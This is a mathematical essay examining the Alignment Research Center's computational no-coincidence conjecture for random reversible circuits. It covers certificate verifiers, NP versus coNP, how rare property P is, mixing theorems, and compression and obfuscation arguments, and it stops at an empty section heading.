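Suppose first that certificates can have any length. A certificate can then list all $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in *n* zeros, together with the result of every gate, and V can check the list line by line. V never makes a mistake, and it runs in time polynomial in the length of what it reads. For *n* = 10 the list has 1,048,576 entries, which a computer can check easily, but for *n* = 100 no computer could store the list. Step 2 of the proof fails because the certificate for a formula with *m* variables would have at least $2^m$ entries, so W would no longer show that unsatisfiability is in NP.

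Cook and Reckhow's proof systems are verifiers of this kind for tautologies, because the definition sets no limit on the length of a proof, as *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* points out. NP ≠ coNP then means that every such system has *hard* tautologies, whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula.

Which formulas are hard depends on the proof system. *Resolution* refutes a formula by repeatedly applying one rule, which combines "*x* or A" with "not *x* or B" to give "A or B", until it reaches a contradiction. As Krajíček recounts, Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long refutations for the formulas stating that too many pigeons fit into too few holes. Buss later formalised a counting argument to give polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle in *Frege systems*, the ordinary textbook calculi.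 The principle therefore has short certificates for a verifier that checks Frege proofs, but not for one that checks resolution refutations. Proving NP ≠ coNP would require showing that every possible proof system, including those that nobody has invented, has hard tautologies.

If we restore the limit on certificate length but let V accept circuits without property P, a verifier that accepts every circuit on the empty certificate meets the requirements. Step 3 then fails because W accepts satisfiable formulas as well as unsatisfiable ones. The proof uses V only on circuits that the reduction builds, so false acceptances elsewhere do no harm. Even among the reduction's circuits, V could make finitely many mistakes, since we could give it a list of the circuits to reject. The averaged conjecture limits the share of false acceptances but not which circuits they occur on. After padding, the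 reduction's circuits consist almost entirely of identity gates and form a negligible part of ARC's distribution, so V could accept all of them and still keep its share of false acceptances far below 1%.

If V is allowed to miss some circuits with property P, then some V needs no certificates. For example, V can follow the last wire and accept if every gate on it either keeps or flips that wire's bit, whatever the other two bits are, and an odd number of gates flip it. An input that ends in 0 then gives an output that ends in 1, so V never accepts a circuit that lacks P. This V accepts the circuit that negates every bit, but it misses most circuits built from formulas, because whether their flag wire flips depends on a computed value. Step 2 fails for every unsatisfiable formula whose circuit V misses.

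Accepting 99% of the circuits with property P wouldn't be enough either, because V could accept almost all of them and still miss every circuit that came from a formula. Circuits that pass the last-wire test are rare among random circuits, but they vastly outnumber those that the reduction builds, since the test restricts one gate per layer and the reduction fixes nearly every gate.

### Circuits that a verifier must miss

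Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, which would limit what verifiers can do. Let V be a polynomial-time verifier that never accepts a circuit without property P, and fix any polynomial limit on the length of its certificates. If NP ≠ coNP, V misses infinitely many circuits with property P, meaning that it accepts no certificate for them within the limit. If it missed only finitely many, we could list them and have V accept everything on the list. V would then be an exact verifier for property P, and by the equivalence NP would equal coNP. The same argument shows that V misses infinitely many of the circuits that the reduction builds from unsatisfiable formulas.

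For any circuit with property P, some verifier has that circuit on a built-in list and accepts it immediately. The theorem is that each verifier fails to accept infinitely many such circuits, and these circuits can differ from one verifier to the next.

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, cites a theorem by Schöning that if NP ≠ coNP, there are at least $2^{cn}$ hard tautologies among formulas of length *n*, for some constant *c* > 0. Later results that DeDeo cites show that a clever choice of axioms doesn't remove them unless an axiom of similar length is added for each one. Hard tautologies may still be a small share of the total. If *c* were one half, the bound for length 1,000 would be $2^{500}$ out of $2^{1000}$ strings. The theorem is therefore compatible with nearly all tautologies having short proofs.

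### Reasons that are weaker than proofs

DeDeo uses these results to argue against Gowers's no-coincidence principle. He proposes a weaker version, on which an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reasonably efficient proof. Without some condition on length, the principle would be almost empty. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture failed for some even number *N* with a thousand digits, so that *N* was not the sum of two primes. One could prove this by listing every prime *p* below *N* and showing that *N* − *p* is never prime, but the list would have more than $10^{995}$ entries, and nobody would call it a good reason. A list of all $2^{2n}$ inputs to a circuit is unsatisfying in the same way.

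If NP ≠ coNP, many truths have no efficient proof, and DeDeo finds it puzzling that mathematicians so rarely seem to run into them. This objection to the principle is incomplete, because a tautology can be hard to prove without being an outrageous coincidence. But ARC counts every instance of property P as an outrageous coincidence, so the objection does apply in its setting. If NP ≠ coNP and a reason has to be a short certificate that is never accepted for a false claim, no single verifier can recognise reasons for all the coincidences in that setting.

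The circuits that a verifier misses would then lack a short proof in the verifier's proof system. They could still have property P for a reason, because Gowers and ARC both allow reasons that are not proofs. ARC's example was the heuristic explanation of Chebyshev's bias.

Gowers describes another case in his discussion of Goldbach's conjecture. On average, an even number divisible by 3 can be written as a sum of two primes in roughly twice as many ways as other even numbers. If *N* is a multiple of 3 and *p* is a prime other than 3, then *N* − *p* can't be a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If *N* is not a multiple of 3, then *N* − *p* is a multiple of 3 for about half of all primes *p*, so it can't be prime unless it equals 3. This explains the factor of two, and a formula based on such reasoning closely matches the actual counts. But the reasoning treats primes as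 if they were random, and nobody has proved that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

DeDeo also considers this way out. He accepts that the Riemann hypothesis's many unexpected consequences in apparently unrelated fields might count as a reason for it to be true, although they don't guarantee an efficient proof. But he worries that reasons of this kind would make the no-coincidence principle a dangerous guide, because mathematicians use it to choose which lemmas to work on, and a lemma they believe but can't prove is seldom useful. He therefore takes the principle's success in practice as evidence that good reasons come with efficient proofs. However, that success comes from questions mathematicians chose to study, whereas ARC's conjecture covers every circuit. ARC also doesn't need its explanations to lead to proofs.

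ARC compares its verifier to a proof checker with a lower standard. A certificate is valid if it gives compelling evidence that the circuit *may* have property P, so V can accept some circuits that don't have it. ARC doesn't expect a proof that such a verifier works. It thinks its conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it sees no way to rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance.

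## How rare the property is among random reversible circuits

The 1% allowance in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) averaged conjecture makes sense only if far fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P, since the verifier must accept every circuit that has it. How rare the property is depends on how we draw the circuits.

### Treating the circuit as a random permutation

An input is *bad* if it ends in *n* zeros and its output does too. A circuit has property P when it has no bad inputs.

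ARC estimates the chance of this by pretending that a random circuit computes a uniformly random permutation of the $2^{3n}$ strings. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each is bad with chance $2^{-n}$. If these events were independent, the chance that none of them happens would be

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

They aren't quite independent, because two inputs can't share an output. The exact chance is smaller by a factor that approaches *e* as *n* grows. This chance is one in 70 for *n* = 1, one in 217 for *n* = 2 and about one in 9,500 for *n* = 3. For *n* = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

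ARC infers from this estimate that any circuit with property P must have some special structure. This inference requires the chance multiplied by the number of circuits to be far below 1, since otherwise we would expect some circuits to have the property by luck. Suppose each circuit behaves like an independently drawn permutation. With *n* = 10, ARC's random process can produce more than $10^{6400}$ different circuits, and we would expect more than $10^{5900}$ of them to have property P by luck. With *n* = 20, there are fewer than $10^{64{,}000}$ circuits and the chance is about $10^{-455{,}000}$, so we should expect none to have it by luck.

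Lucky circuits with small *n* are not a problem for the conjecture, because a verifier can try all their inputs. It can also do this for very large circuits, because its running time may be polynomial in the size of the circuit. On 3*n* wires, we should expect lucky circuits only once the number of gates reaches roughly $2^n$, and at that size trying all $2^{2n}$ inputs takes polynomial time.

### Circuits with a simple reason for the property

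A random circuit of ARC's kind is not a random permutation, because it has only *n*³ gates. He and O'Donnell (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* that almost all permutations such gates can produce need a number of gates exponential in the number of wires. ARC acknowledges that the true chance of P is much higher than $e^{-2^n}$. We can see how much higher by counting circuits in which P has an obvious cause.

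Pick one of the last *n* wires, and suppose that every gate it enters leaves its bit unchanged, except the gate in the last layer, which flips it. The circuit then has property P, by the same argument as in the last-wire test. A random gate always flips a given bit with chance 576/40,320 = 1/70, and it leaves the bit unchanged with the same chance. The wire passes through *n*² gates, one per layer, so

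$$\Pr[\text{P}] \ge 70^{-n^2}.$$

At *n* = 10 this simple bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵, compared with an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for a random permutation. Property P is thus at least $10^{260}$ times as common among random circuits as among random permutations. The bound first exceeds the estimate at *n* = 9, and the ratio then grows extremely fast because $2^n$ doubles at every step while *n*² grows slowly.

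The true chance is higher. If we let each gate either keep or flip the bit and require only an odd number of flips, the bound becomes $\tfrac12 \cdot 35^{-n^2}$, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ at *n* = 10. A gate can also move the bit to another of its three wires. The chance that one of a gate's outputs equals a given input bit or its negation is 6/70. After an odd number of flips, the bit must finish on one of the last *n* wires, which has a chance of about 1/3. Including all ten possible starting wires gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷. In each of these circuits, a short note about one bit explains why the property holds, so it is not a coincidence.

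### An upper bound from pairs of inputs

These bounds show that P is more common than the random-permutation estimate suggests, but the 1% allowance requires an upper bound on how common P is. Knowing how the circuit acts on two inputs at a time is enough to prove one.

Let *X* be the number of bad inputs. If each output is uniformly random, *X* has mean $2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$. If the outputs for any two inputs are also independent, the variance of *X* is the sum of the variances for the individual inputs:

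$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n}(1-2^{-n}) \le 2^n.$$

Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity lies at distance *d* or more from its mean with chance at most its variance divided by *d*². Having no bad inputs means that *X* lies $2^n$ below its mean, so

$$\Pr[\text{P}] = \Pr[X=0] \le \frac{2^n}{(2^n)^2} = 2^{-n}.$$

For *n* = 10 this is about one in a thousand, and for *n* = 100 about 10⁻³⁰. These values are far larger than $e^{-2^n}$ but well below 1%.

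Pairwise independence alone can't give a much better bound. In a random *affine* permutation, every output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly negated. For any two inputs, the pair of outputs has the same distribution as under a uniformly random permutation, yet property P holds with probability about $2^{-n-1}$. It holds when the XOR of some of the last *n* output bits is 1 on every input that ends in *n* zeros.

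Real circuits give only approximate independence. If the probability of any event involving two outputs differs from its ideal value by at most δ, the bound becomes roughly $2^{-n} + 2^{2n}\delta$. An error of $2^{-3n}$ keeps the bound near $2^{-n}$, but a constant error, even one in a million, makes it useless for large *n*.

### What the mixing theorems cover

In 1996 Gowers began the study of how fast random reversible circuits mix their inputs, analysing circuits of random three-bit gates as a model of block ciphers. The standard measure is *approximate k-wise independence*. A random permutation is approximately *k*-wise independent, with error δ, if the joint distribution of its outputs on any *k* distinct inputs is within δ of that of *k* distinct strings drawn at random. The Chebyshev argument needs *k* = 2.

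Gates must act on at least three wires to work for larger *k*. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that gates on two wires produce only affine permutations. These fail at *k* = 4, because the output for the XOR of three inputs is always the XOR of their outputs.

He and O'Donnell work mainly with gates that flip one bit depending on the values of two others, like the dilations in the reduction from formulas. Any of the 16 functions of two bits may determine the flip, including the constant 1, which gives a NOT gate. Their main theorem is about *brickwork* circuits, in which each gate acts on three neighbouring wires and the layers are offset like rows of bricks. In a circuit with *m* wires, a depth of about *mk*², up to logarithmic factors, makes the outputs *k*-wise independent with an error exponentially small in *mk*. ARC's circuits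 have *m* = 3*n* wires and *n*² layers, while the theorem's depth for *k* = 2 grows in proportion to *n*, up to logarithmic factors.

Gay and colleagues arrange the wires in a square grid and reduce the depth to about $\sqrt{m}\,k^3$. Their error is $2^{-\sqrt{m}\,k}$, which is too large for the Chebyshev argument when *k* = 2. Making it small enough would require raising *k* to about $\sqrt{m}$, which would increase the depth to about *m*². Their one-dimensional theorem has an error of $2^{-mk}$, which is small enough when *k* = 2.

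ARC assigns wires to gates at random, so circuits with a fixed arrangement are a poor match. A closer model adds one gate at a time on three randomly chosen wires. He and O'Donnell analyse this model too, both for their restricted gates and for arbitrary bijections on three bits. *More Efficient $k$-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) improves the bound on the number of gates to about *mk* log(1/δ). With *k* = 2 and δ = $2^{-3n}$, this is of order *n*² up to logarithmic factors, well below the *n*³ gates in ARC's circuits. An older bound by Brodsky and Hoory, of order *m*³*k*², is of order *n*³ here, and its unspecified constant could put it above ARC's number of gates.

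Even this model differs from ARC's, in which every wire enters exactly one gate in each layer. *Optimal Scaling of Unitary Design Formation in $U(1)$-Symmetric Random Circuits* (2026) comes closer by grouping gates that share no wires into parallel layers, but its layers still have a different distribution from ARC's. None of these theorems applies directly to ARC's circuits.

For pairs of inputs, a direct argument fills the gap. When one of ARC's random circuits runs on two different inputs, we can mark the wires on which the two runs differ. If none of the three wires entering a gate is marked, none is marked afterwards. Otherwise, the gate replaces the marks with one of the seven non-empty patterns, each equally likely. These patterns contain 12 marks in total, so an isolated mark becomes 12/7 marks on average. The marks never disappear completely, and they typically spread to a fixed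 share of the wires within a number of layers proportional to log *n*.

From then on, the starting pattern soon stops mattering. Suppose two different patterns of marks pass through the same wire assignments and receive the same new pattern at every gate where both have marks entering. Over a stretch of layers proportional to log *n*, the two patterns become identical with at least some fixed positive probability. The circuit has *n*² layers, so it contains on the order of *n*²/log *n* such stretches. The chance that the patterns still differ at the end is therefore at most $e^{-cn^2/\log n}$ for some constant *c* > 0, which is far below $2^{-3n}$ for large *n*.

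The first run's output is uniformly random regardless of the marks, so the outputs for any two inputs are nearly independent. The chance that one of ARC's own circuits has property P is therefore at most about $2^{-n}$ for large *n*. This confirms that the share of random circuits with the property tends to zero, which Hilton told De Bona ARC thought very likely.

Larger values of *k* give stronger bounds. Replacing the square in Chebyshev's argument with a *k*th power, for even *k*, lowers the bound to about $2^{-kn/2}$, apart from factors that depend on *k*. According to a later theorem that Gay and colleagues quote, about *m*(*mk* + log(1/δ)) gates on random wires are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With *n*³ gates, *k* can then be almost proportional to *n*, so the chance of P when we add gates one at a time is at most $2^{-n^2}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.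 Following a single bit gives a lower bound of the same form, since about *n*² gates touch each wire. ARC's layered circuits probably behave the same way, although the argument about marks covers only *k* = 2.

### The conjecture about pseudorandom permutations

ARC justifies its random-permutation estimate by citing a conjecture that random reversible circuits of depth roughly *n* are *pseudorandom permutations*. A permutation is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm that can query it on inputs of its choice can distinguish it from a truly random one with more than negligible advantage. The conjecture is unproven and separate from the mixing theorems. Those theorems apply even to observers with unlimited computing power, but only when they see *k* outputs for inputs fixed in advance. The conjecture covers polynomial-time algorithms that make any polynomial number of queries.

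Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that any composition of reversible gates that is 4-wise independent with exponentially small error is already pseudorandom. In support, Gay and colleagues observe that every known efficient attack on block ciphers fails once approximate 4-wise independence holds. One-way functions are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under the standard assumption that they exist, He and O'Donnell prove that for any fixed *d* ≥ 3, no polynomial-time algorithm with query access can decide whether a permutation on *m* bits has a reversible circuit of size at most $m^d$. But their proof uses specially constructed circuits, so it doesn't settle whether random ones are pseudorandom.

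Pseudorandomness of this kind wouldn't by itself make P rare. An algorithm that makes $q$ queries can distinguish a random permutation with property P from an unrestricted random permutation only with an advantage of order $q/2^n$, because bad inputs are so sparse that its queries are unlikely to find one. A family of permutations could therefore be pseudorandom even if all its members had the property. To conclude that P is rare, we would need security against algorithms that make somewhat more than $2^n$ queries, enough to find a bad input by sampling. The pairwise argument doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on an algorithm detecting anything.

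### Other ways of drawing a circuit

Following two runs also shows why deep ordinary random circuits, which ARC used in its first drafts, mostly compute constant functions. Suppose each wire in a new layer holds a random function of two randomly chosen wires from the previous layer. If the runs differ on a share *d* of the wires, a new wire reads at least one differing wire with probability 2*d* − *d*². When it does, its value differs between the runs half the time, so the expected share of differing wires in the new layer is *d* − *d*²/2, which is less than *d*. Once the runs agree on a whole layer, they agree on every later layer, and in a deep enough circuit this happens for all inputs. Reversible gates prevent this because they never map two different strings to the same string.

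Reversible circuits made only of Toffoli gates never have property P, because they leave the all-zeros string and every string with a single 1 unchanged. Each circuit therefore has at least 2*n* + 1 bad inputs. ARC's conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits, since a verifier could reject all of them and always be right. The mixing theorems don't apply to this case. He and O'Donnell show that restricting the gates slows mixing only by a constant factor if the remaining gates can still generate every bijection on three bits, which Toffoli gates can't.

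The balance between free inputs and constrained outputs matters as well. ARC considers a reversible circuit that ignores the first *n* wires and has no discernible structure on the other 2*n*. Only *n* free input bits now affect the result, so there are $2^n$ relevant cases, each bad with chance $2^{-n}$. The expected number of bad cases is 1, and the chance that there are none is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx 1/e \approx 37\%.$$

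In such a circuit, property P is no coincidence. If the circuit ignores only *j* of the first 2*n* wires, the same calculation gives a probability of about $e^{-2^{n-j}}$, so the property quickly becomes rare as *j* falls below *n*.

Researchers have also looked for a suitable distribution closer to the neural networks that ARC wants to explain. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies randomly initialised networks with suitably scaled weights. It proves, within a standard approximation for wide networks, that their outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function (the function each neuron applies to its weighted inputs) is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard normal distribution. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets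 it only after $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is subtracted from its output.

With unshifted ReLU, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer, much as in deep ordinary circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. Their property P is that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative.

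This choice of property has the same problem as the circuit that ignores *n* wires. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of bad inputs is 1. If the outputs behave as if independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, so a verifier that accepts all of them can't reject 99% of random networks. Checking only the first *n*/2 outputs would repair the statement by raising the expected number of bad inputs to $2^{n/2}$. Proving that the repaired property is rare with Chebyshev's inequality would require the dependence between outputs to be exponentially small, but for networks of polynomial width, Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem guarantees only that it is polynomially small.

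## What a verifier may do when 1% of random circuits can fool it

Far fewer than 1% of ARC's random circuits have property P, so a verifier V can accept all that do and still wrongly accept almost 1% of random circuits. It may make no other kind of error, so it must accept every circuit with property P, however rare or strange. If V missed even one for each *n*, it would fail, because a built-in list can't hold infinitely many exceptions.

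Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. But the conjecture could be false even if each verifier misses only a vanishing share of the circuits with property P.

### Where the collapse proof breaks

To prove that an exact verifier would make NP equal to coNP, we turn a formula F into a circuit $C_F$ and run V on it. When F is satisfiable, $C_F$ lacks property P, and the proof works only if V rejects $C_F$ with every certificate. The averaged conjecture allows V to accept $C_F$, as long as at most 1% of random circuits fool V.

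Before padding, the reduction's circuits don't have the shape that ARC's random process produces, so V can accept all such circuits and none will count toward the 1% of random circuits allowed to fool it. This loophole proves little, since ARC doesn't think the details of the distribution matter much. The padded circuits are a better test because they have the same shape as ARC's random circuits.

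A padded circuit has *n*³ gates, and at most 2*s* + 1 of them do anything. Since *n* is at least *s* + 1, more than half are always identity gates. In the "*a* and *b*" example it is 5 of 8. So let V accept every circuit in which more than half of the gates are the identity, on an empty certificate. There are at most $2^{n^3}$ ways to choose the places where the identity gates go, and a random circuit has identity gates in more than half of its places, chosen in advance, with chance at most $40320^{-n^3/2}$. Therefore

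$$\Pr[\text{more than half identity gates}] \le 2^{n^3}\cdot 40320^{-n^3/2} \approx 2^{-6.6\,n^3}.$$

For *n* = 8 this is below $10^{-1000}$, so the rule uses practically none of the 1%. But V now accepts $C_F$ for every formula F, satisfiable or not. The algorithm W, meant to certify unsatisfiability, therefore accepts every formula, and NP = coNP doesn't follow.

A more careful reduction could hide its filler by putting random gates in one layer and their inverses in the next, so that no type of gate is unusually common. V could then also accept circuits in which the next layer undoes most gates, since random circuits almost never have this structure either.

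### Reductions with few outputs

A single rule replaces these case-by-case responses. Let *f* be any polynomial-time reduction from formulas to circuits of ARC's shape. V reads a formula F as the certificate, computes *f*(F), and accepts if the result is the given circuit C. (This assumes that *f* doesn't shrink formulas drastically, which would make the certificate too long.) V then accepts every output of *f*, and the exception rate rises by at most the share of circuits that are outputs of *f*.

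For the reduction from formulas, this share is tiny. With *n* = 10, the reduction handles formulas with up to nine gates and 20 variables. Each formula can be written in fewer than 150 bits, so the reduction has fewer than $2^{150}$ outputs. ARC's process has about $2^{21{,}300}$ equally likely outcomes at this size. If the reduction also makes random choices, the certificate can include them. Filling the layers in pairs leaves about half of the circuit free, so even then the outputs are only about one in $2^{10{,}000}$ of all circuits.

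Suppose the averaged conjecture is true, and some verifier satisfies it with an error rate slightly below the allowed 1%. If we add the rule for *f* to this verifier, it still satisfies the conjecture, and it accepts all outputs of *f*. So running an arbitrary valid verifier on the outputs of *f* can't prove that NP = coNP. To avoid this problem, a reduction would need outputs without property P that make up around 1% of the circuits of some size, for infinitely many sizes. The formula and the random choices would then together have to contain almost as many bits as the circuit's description.

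In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona concedes that a reduction's outputs might all fall in the set that V wrongly accepts, even though at least 99% of the circuits without P lie outside it. He answers that chaining reductions, for instance from circuits to satisfiability and back, would probably remove any structure that V recognises. However, a chain of polynomial-time reductions is itself a polynomial-time reduction. If its outputs are still a tiny share of all circuits, V can accept them by the same rule, even if they have no visible structure.

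### Structure that only suggests the property

When a commenter asked whether ARC thought its conjecture much more likely than NP = coNP, Hilton replied that ARC also believes NP ≠ coNP. He said the difference between 99% and 100% is important because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. In a very long random string of bits, for example, the share of zeros almost always lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, but a few strings fall outside that range. V therefore only has to detect structure showing that the circuit is non-random in a way that could cause property P.

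Hilton's example is a verifier V that first checks the proportions of the different types of gates. If they differ too much from those of a random circuit, he writes, V can immediately "reject" the circuit as possibly structured. The word is confusing because, in the conjecture's terms, V *accepts* the circuit. A verifier that rejected every circuit with unusual gate proportions would wrongly reject the circuit that negates every bit.

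A simple test of this kind counts the gates that are even permutations, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. Half of the 40,320 bijections on three bits are even. With *n* = 100, a random circuit has a million gates, so the number of even gates averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. If V accepts whenever the count is more than 1,500 away from that average, it accepts about 0.3% of random circuits. It also accepts every padded circuit from the reduction, because the padding consists of identity gates, which are even.

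In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center explains why some false acceptances are inevitable. About 37% of the circuits that ignore their first *n* wires and are otherwise unstructured have property P by chance, and V has to accept them. The other 63% look the same, except that on average one or two of the $2^n$ relevant cases fail. At *n* = 100, an exact verifier would need a short certificate that none of about 10³⁰ unstructured cases fails, and nobody knows what it could consist of. ARC concludes that V should accept any circuit that leaves those wires untouched. This keeps V within the 1% limit, because a random circuit leaves any given wire untouched in all *n*² layers with probability only $70^{-n^2}$.

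V may use this rule because untouched wires are rare, whether or not they have anything to do with P. If only one of the first 2*n* wires is untouched and *n* = 10, the chance that the circuit has P by luck is still only about $e^{-512}$. The untouched wire explains almost nothing, but V may still accept the circuit. Hilton wants V to look for structure that could cause P, but the formal statement doesn't require this.

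Before ARC turned to circuits, it tried a simpler setting where the effect of the allowance can be seen in full. The setting is a random network on three groups of *n* points, in which each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about $1/\sqrt n$. The coincidence is an unusually large number of triangles, of order $n^{1.75}$ or slightly more, compared with about $n^{1.5}$ in a typical network of this kind. V must run in linear time here, because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles. Hilton reports that a suitable verifier exists.

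One verifier that works takes the name of a single point as its certificate. With *n* = 10,000 and a joining probability of 1/100, each point has about 100 neighbours in each of the other two groups, and about 100 of the 10,000 pairs between these two sets of neighbours are joined. Each point is therefore in about 100 triangles, and the network has about a million. If the network has ten million, some point in the first group must be in at least 1,000. The certificate names this point, and V marks its neighbours and reads through the list of edges once to count the triangles. V also accepts networks that have such a point but an ordinary total, but this doesn't matter because a random network practically never contains such a point. ARC thought this version was true for a rather uninteresting reason and moved on to look for a richer setting.

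### Accepting every circuit that a short program can print

All the rules so far rely on the circuits in question having shorter descriptions than random ones. This suggests a verifier that accepts any circuit with a short description of any kind. ARC doesn't propose this verifier, but a counting argument shows that it satisfies the limit on false acceptances.

ARC's process is equally likely to produce each circuit of its shape with 3*n* wires. Let *N* be the number of these circuits, and let *b* be $\log_2 N$, rounded down, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of them. At *n* = 10, *b* is about 21,300. The certificate is a program of at most *b* − 8 bits in a fixed programming language. V runs it for a fixed polynomial number of steps, such as $|C|^{10}$, and accepts if it prints C.

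There are fewer than $2^{b-7}$ programs of this length, and each prints at most one circuit. The share of circuits that V accepts is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{b-7}}{N} \le \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.8\%.$$

If every sufficiently large circuit with property P has such a program, this V proves the averaged conjecture. (V can accept all circuits of other shapes, and it can check small ones by trying every input.)

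Many circuits with P do have one. If more than half of a circuit's gates are the identity, a program can list their places and save more than six bits per gate. If every gate on one of the last *n* wires either keeps or flips that wire's bit, each of those *n*² gates is one of 1,152 types instead of 40,320, which saves about five bits per gate. The program's text takes some space, but its length doesn't grow with *n*. If a reduction is fast enough and has few outputs, those outputs also qualify, since a program can contain the formula and the instructions for translating it.

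Without the time limit, every large circuit with property P would qualify. A program could go through all circuits of the given size in order, test each one for P on all $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs, and print the *k*-th one that passes. The program needs only *n* and *k*. Because at most about one circuit in $2^n$ has the property, writing *k* takes about *n* fewer bits than describing an arbitrary circuit. But for some circuits the program would need far more than $2^b$ steps, so whether this verifier works depends on whether short programs can also print these circuits within the time limit.

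The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the *time-bounded* version limits how long the program may run. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, calls it a simple exercise to show that a strange property lowers the ordinary version. Its current best guess is that certain kinds of compression are the best way to communicate structure. Its example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data. A short program can reproduce the network from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but this takes a very long computation. The account suggests supplementing such a program with longer programs that run faster.

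Nobody knows whether every circuit with property P has a short and fast program. In informal notes, awestover expects the no-coincidence principle to hold for many roughly "compressible" systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. Scott Aaronson is also sceptical. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he discusses a version for neural networks and thinks that a network with the unlikely property may, by default, have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

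Eric Neyman of ARC reports a little evidence on the other side, from experiments with small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with property P. In each case, the reason the circuit had P was obvious from looking at it. This is expected, because circuits with an obvious reason soon outnumber those that have P by luck as layers are added. In a circuit with *n* layers, the chance that the last wire passes the simple keep-or-flip test is about $\tfrac12\cdot 35^{-n}$. At *n* = 4 this is 3 × 10⁻⁷, while a random permutation has P with a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the gap widens quickly after that. This evidence concerns typical circuits with P, but the conjecture could fail because of extremely untypical ones. Neyman says that the experiments leave the question open for large circuits.

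Even if the compression verifier works, it explains very little. At *n* = 10, it accepts a circuit whose last fifty gates are all of the same type, because the repetition saves about 750 bits. Such a circuit almost certainly lacks property P. ARC anticipates such outcomes, remarking that its conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

### Circuits with a disguised reason

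An obvious way to look for a counterexample is to build a circuit that has property P for a simple reason and then hide the reason. We could start with the circuit that negates every bit and make many small changes that preserve its function, such as inserting a gate followed by its inverse, exchanging neighbouring gates that share no wires, or replacing a few gates with others that have the same combined effect. After enough changes, nobody would recognise the original row of NOT gates, but the circuit would still have property P.

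In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose changes of this kind as a method of *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but hides how. The usual goal is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart the disguised versions of two programs that have equal length and compute the same function. They think it plausible that in a long enough random circuit with a prescribed function, any stretch that isn't too long looks like an ordinary random circuit to polynomial-time algorithms, even if the whole circuit does nothing.

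Disguised circuits are still not a counterexample, because the list of changes is a certificate. V starts from the row of NOT gates, repeats the changes one by one, and accepts if it arrives at C. Each change involves only a few wires, so V can check with a small truth table that the change preserves the function. V never accepts a circuit without property P this way, so it doesn't need the 1% allowance. A certificate only has to exist, so it doesn't matter that someone who sees only the finished circuit can't find the list.

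The same works for any fixed polynomial-time process that uses random bits and always produces circuits with property P. The random bits that produced C are a certificate for C, and V reruns the process with them. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes a similar idea in ARC's plans for neural networks. Analysing a finished network may be hopeless if somebody has obfuscated its weights, so ARC wants to follow the training process and record structure as it appears.

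Obfuscation does threaten the stronger conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm could do V's job without a certificate, which Aaronson mentions as one somebody might make. Suppose a process produces circuits with property P that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random circuits. An algorithm that accepted all the disguised circuits would then accept nearly all random circuits too. The row of NOT gates is too simple a starting point, because running the disguised circuit on one input is enough to distinguish it from a random circuit. The process would have to begin with circuits that have P but whose function looks random. That is conceivable, since bad inputs are so sparse that fast algorithms can't notice their absence by sampling.

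A single verifier for all processes is much harder to find than a separate verifier for each. It must run within one fixed polynomial bound, say $|C|^{10}$ steps, and some process might take $|C|^{11}$ steps to produce circuits that no faster process can produce. With slightly more than polynomial time, such as $|C|^{\log|C|}$ steps, V could repeat any polynomial-time process for large enough circuits, but the conjecture requires V to run in polynomial time.

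V also needs a basis for relying on the process. It could require a description of the process and a proof that all its outputs have property P, but there might be no short proof even when they all do. V could then use the compression rule, which needs no proof but works only if the process uses fewer random bits than it takes to describe the circuit. A process that makes a great many random changes may use more.

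Lists of small changes cannot cover all the cases either, unless NP = coNP. Jordan showed that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same function is coNP-complete. If a list of polynomial length always led from one circuit to any other that computes the same function, the list would be a certificate that the two are equivalent, and NP would equal coNP. The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including circuits that no efficient process would produce.

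### Families that certify themselves

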